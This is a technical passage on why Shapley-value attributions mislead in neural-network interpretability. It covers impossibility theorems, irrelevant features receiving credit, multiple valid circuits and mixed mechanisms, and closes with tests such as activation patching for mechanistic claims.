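Judging by the images that most activate them, the highest-valued filters in the early layers of Inception-v3 seem to distinguish white from black, or vertical stripes from smooth surfaces, while those in later layers seem to respond to how colourful or crowded a picture is. These labels rest on a few images per filter, and a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Zhang and colleagues describe sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a larger set of features, few of them active at once, in the hope that each has one meaning. If a researcher made those features the players in the Shapley calculation, a high value would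 at least belong to something easier to interpret.

### Scores that can't predict small changes

People often use attribution scores to predict how a small change to a feature would affect a model's output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for input features, such predictions can be no better than guessing. The result covers any method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus the model's average output over a set of baseline inputs. It is linear if, for any model that is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

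The theorem also assumes that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood being studied around the current input. It further assumes that the family of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Moderately large ReLU networks meet this second condition.

Under these assumptions, for any behaviour near the current input and any score, some model in the family has both. It follows that any test which uses only the score to choose between two behaviours, such as rising and falling, satisfies

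specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Here sensitivity is the lowest probability that the test recognises one of the two behaviours, taken over all models that have it. Specificity is the same probability for the other behaviour. Tossing a coin gives 1/2 for each.

Models that use a feature differently can give it the same Shapley value. Suppose x is the only feature, its current value is 0 and its baseline values are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The models f(x) = x, f(x) = −x and f(x) = 0 all output 0 at the current value and average 0 over the baseline, so x scores 0 in each. Yet the output rises with x in the first model, falls in the second and never changes in the third. Ablating x by itself also gives 0 in all three.

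The theorem applies to the neurons of a single layer if we treat their activations as the inputs and the rest of the network as the model. Shapley values computed for the network's output are then complete and linear, whether the ablation uses zeros, means or resampled activations. If the later layers are flexible enough, a neuron's value guarantees nothing about how slightly increasing its activation would affect the output. Bilodeau and colleagues extend the result to groups of features, which covers attention heads, whose outputs are vectors. Components in different layers don't fit the theorem directly, because their activations depend on one another. But a guarantee for all components would also have to hold for the neurons of a single layer, so no such guarantee exists.

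A component's Shapley value is still its average effect when it joins a random coalition, and the theorem does not contradict a researcher who claims only that. The theorem also describes the worst case over a whole family of models, so the problem may be less severe in a particular trained network.

Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and used them to test attribution methods. They checked whether each method could tell if raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Plain gradients and two other local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images. The tests used input features, so they don't show how often Shapley values for neurons are misleading.

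One remedy is to measure the effect of interest directly, by changing the feature and running the model again. If researchers know a limit on how fast the output can change, they can calculate how many runs are enough. For changes to ten features at once, about 20,000 runs would detect a small dependence more than 90 per cent of the time. For a single neuron, the same calculation gives about five runs.

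### Credit for features that make no difference

Huang and Marques-Silva call a feature relevant if it belongs to a minimal set of features whose current values guarantee the prediction. By this logical standard, Shapley values for the models in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) fail in the ways already mentioned for classifiers, giving zero to some relevant features and nonzero values to some irrelevant ones.

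*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a small example with two features, x and y, each either 0 or 1. If x is 1, the output is 1. If x is 0, the output is 3/2 when y is 1 and −1/2 when y is 0. Both features are currently 1. The payoff of a set of features is the average output when those features keep their current values and the others vary.

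| Features kept | Average output |
|---|---|
| neither | 3/4 |
| x | 1 |
| y | 5/4 |
| x and y | 1 |

The current value of x guarantees the output whatever y is, so x is relevant and y is not. But x contributes 1/4 when it is added first and −1/4 when it is added second, so its Shapley value is 0, while y's is 1/4.

The same failure occurs with components, because the Shapley formula uses only the payoffs. Suppose x and y are the activations of two components, and the first blocks or unblocks the second. Resample ablation would give the same table, so the second component would get all the credit despite having no effect on the current answer, and the first, which blocks it, would get none. One-at-a-time ablation does better here, because removing the first component changes the average output from 1 to 5/4, while removing the second changes nothing.

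Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 61.7 per cent of them, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one for at least one of the 16 possible inputs. In 11.9 per cent, some relevant feature has a value of zero. Counted by input rather than by function, the shares are only about 10 and 4 per cent, and most of these functions don't resemble anything a network would learn. However, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in functions with any number of variables.

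Marques-Silva and Huang concluded that the whole approach was "fundamentally flawed". Later papers, including *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) and *The Explanation Game* (2025), attribute the problem to the payoff instead. Létoffé and colleagues use a payoff of 1 for a set of features whose current values guarantee the prediction, and 0 for any other set. With this payoff, x gets 1 and y gets 0, and a feature's value is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. For complex models, they check the guarantee only against a sample of inputs. A researcher could do the same for heads, giving a set of heads a payoff of 1 if the prediction stays the same under every replacement in a sample.

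Choosing a better payoff doesn't recover the information that the Shapley formula discards. In a game with two components and payoffs of only 0 and 1, each component gets a value of 1/2 whether both are needed or either one suffices.

### Several explanations for one network

Even the full table of payoffs may fit more than one mechanism. In the game where A and B are worth 0.6, the circuit of A and C and the circuit of B and C both have perfect faithfulness. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases in networks small enough to search completely. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

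Circuit error, consistent mapping and interchange-intervention accuracy are three standards from circuit research. Circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full network disagree. A mapping from neurons' activations to the variables of a simple algorithm is consistent if reading a variable off the activations gives the same result as computing it with the algorithm. Interchange-intervention accuracy is a further test of the mapping. To measure it, a researcher takes a variable's value from one input, inserts it into a run on another input in both the algorithm and the network, and counts how often the two outputs agree.

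For the XOR network, Méloux and colleagues found many circuits with zero error, and several consistent interpretations of the same circuit. They also found that two different algorithms each reached perfect interchange-intervention accuracy in more than one place in the network. If explanations agree on every payoff, gathering more payoffs can't settle which one is right. It is unclear how often this happens in language models. Language models have many more places where an algorithm could appear to fit, but their tasks also offer many more inputs on which a wrong algorithm can fail.

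Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could accept several explanations, as long as each one predicts the network's behaviour or lets them control it. Those who want a single explanation need stricter criteria or several independent kinds of evidence.

### One task, several mechanisms

A network may also use different mechanisms for different inputs. Suppose A alone handles half the inputs and B alone handles the other half. Averaged over the dataset, the payoff is 1/2 for either component alone and 1 for both together, the same as in the game where each adds half. But on any single input, one component has a value of 1 and the other has a value of 0.

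A component's Shapley value for a dataset is the average of its values for the individual inputs, by additivity, so a researcher can keep the separate values and look for groups among them. This takes no extra runs if every coalition is tested on the same inputs, although the estimates for single inputs are noisier. Ghorbani and Zou drew a new batch of images for each ordering, so their values can't be separated by input.

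Rai and colleagues found that averaging hides separate mechanisms in language models. They used gradient-based edge scores, not Shapley values, but averaged them over a dataset in the same way. They mixed equal numbers of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box, and looked for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This mixed circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition, the same as the circuit found on addition alone, and 0.70 on the box questions, compared with 0.60 for the circuit found on box questions alone. The box circuit scored only 0.12 on addition, so the two tasks evidently rely on different edges. Of the edges in the mixed circuit, 28 per cent were in both single-task circuits, 15 per cent only in the addition circuit, 55 per cent only in the box circuit and 2 per cent in neither.

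Circuits can also differ between variants of a single task. Rai and colleagues changed the wording, difficulty or subject matter of four tasks and checked whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. But circuits for continuing a repeated sequence transferred both ways in all nine pairs. Some of the failures may also come from the edge scores, which are estimates, so Rai and colleagues treat the groups they find as hypotheses about mechanisms.

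### Evidence for a mechanistic claim

The values are still useful for deciding where to look. Ghorbani and Zou point out that researchers often choose neurons to visualise at random. A ranking narrows 17,216 filters to a hundred worth examining, and it can include backups that score near zero when ablated one at a time. Ghorbani and Zou recommend using the values with other interpretation tools. They also describe some filters as "responsible" for biased predictions, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports, because removing a filter can reduce a bias that arises elsewhere.

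Suppose a head has a high Shapley value on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The head might write the name "Mary" to the residual stream, or it might write "the first of the two names", which a later head uses to look up the name. Ablating the head would do the same damage in both cases, so its Shapley value can't show which explanation is correct.

Activation patching can distinguish a head that writes a name from one that writes a position, because it changes the content of the head's output. Suppose we replace that output with the head's output from the same sentence with Anna and Paul in place of Mary and John. The model should then lean towards "Anna" if the head writes a name, but still answer "Mary" if it writes a position.

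If the explanation is right that the head writes only the name, replacing its output with its output from any other sentence whose answer is "Mary" should make no difference, even if Mary comes second there. Claims that two heads are interchangeable need a similar test, because equal Shapley values don't show that they are. This means comparing coalitions that contain one head to the same coalitions with the other head in its place, then checking that both heads respond alike when the names change.

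Examining the head's weights provides evidence without ablation, so it avoids measuring a network with most of its components missing. If the head copies names, its OV circuit should raise the score of whichever name it receives as input, including names that aren't in the original test sentences.

A head that copies the right name might choose it by different rules. It could attend to the first name in the sentence or to the name that appears only once, and both rules pick "Mary" in the original sentence. Changing the opening to "When John and Mary went to the store" distinguishes the rules, because the first one then picks "John". Researchers should write down what each rule predicts for such new sentences before running the model. They should also state which other explanations their tests have ruled out, because Méloux and colleagues found rival algorithms that passed every interchange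 test.
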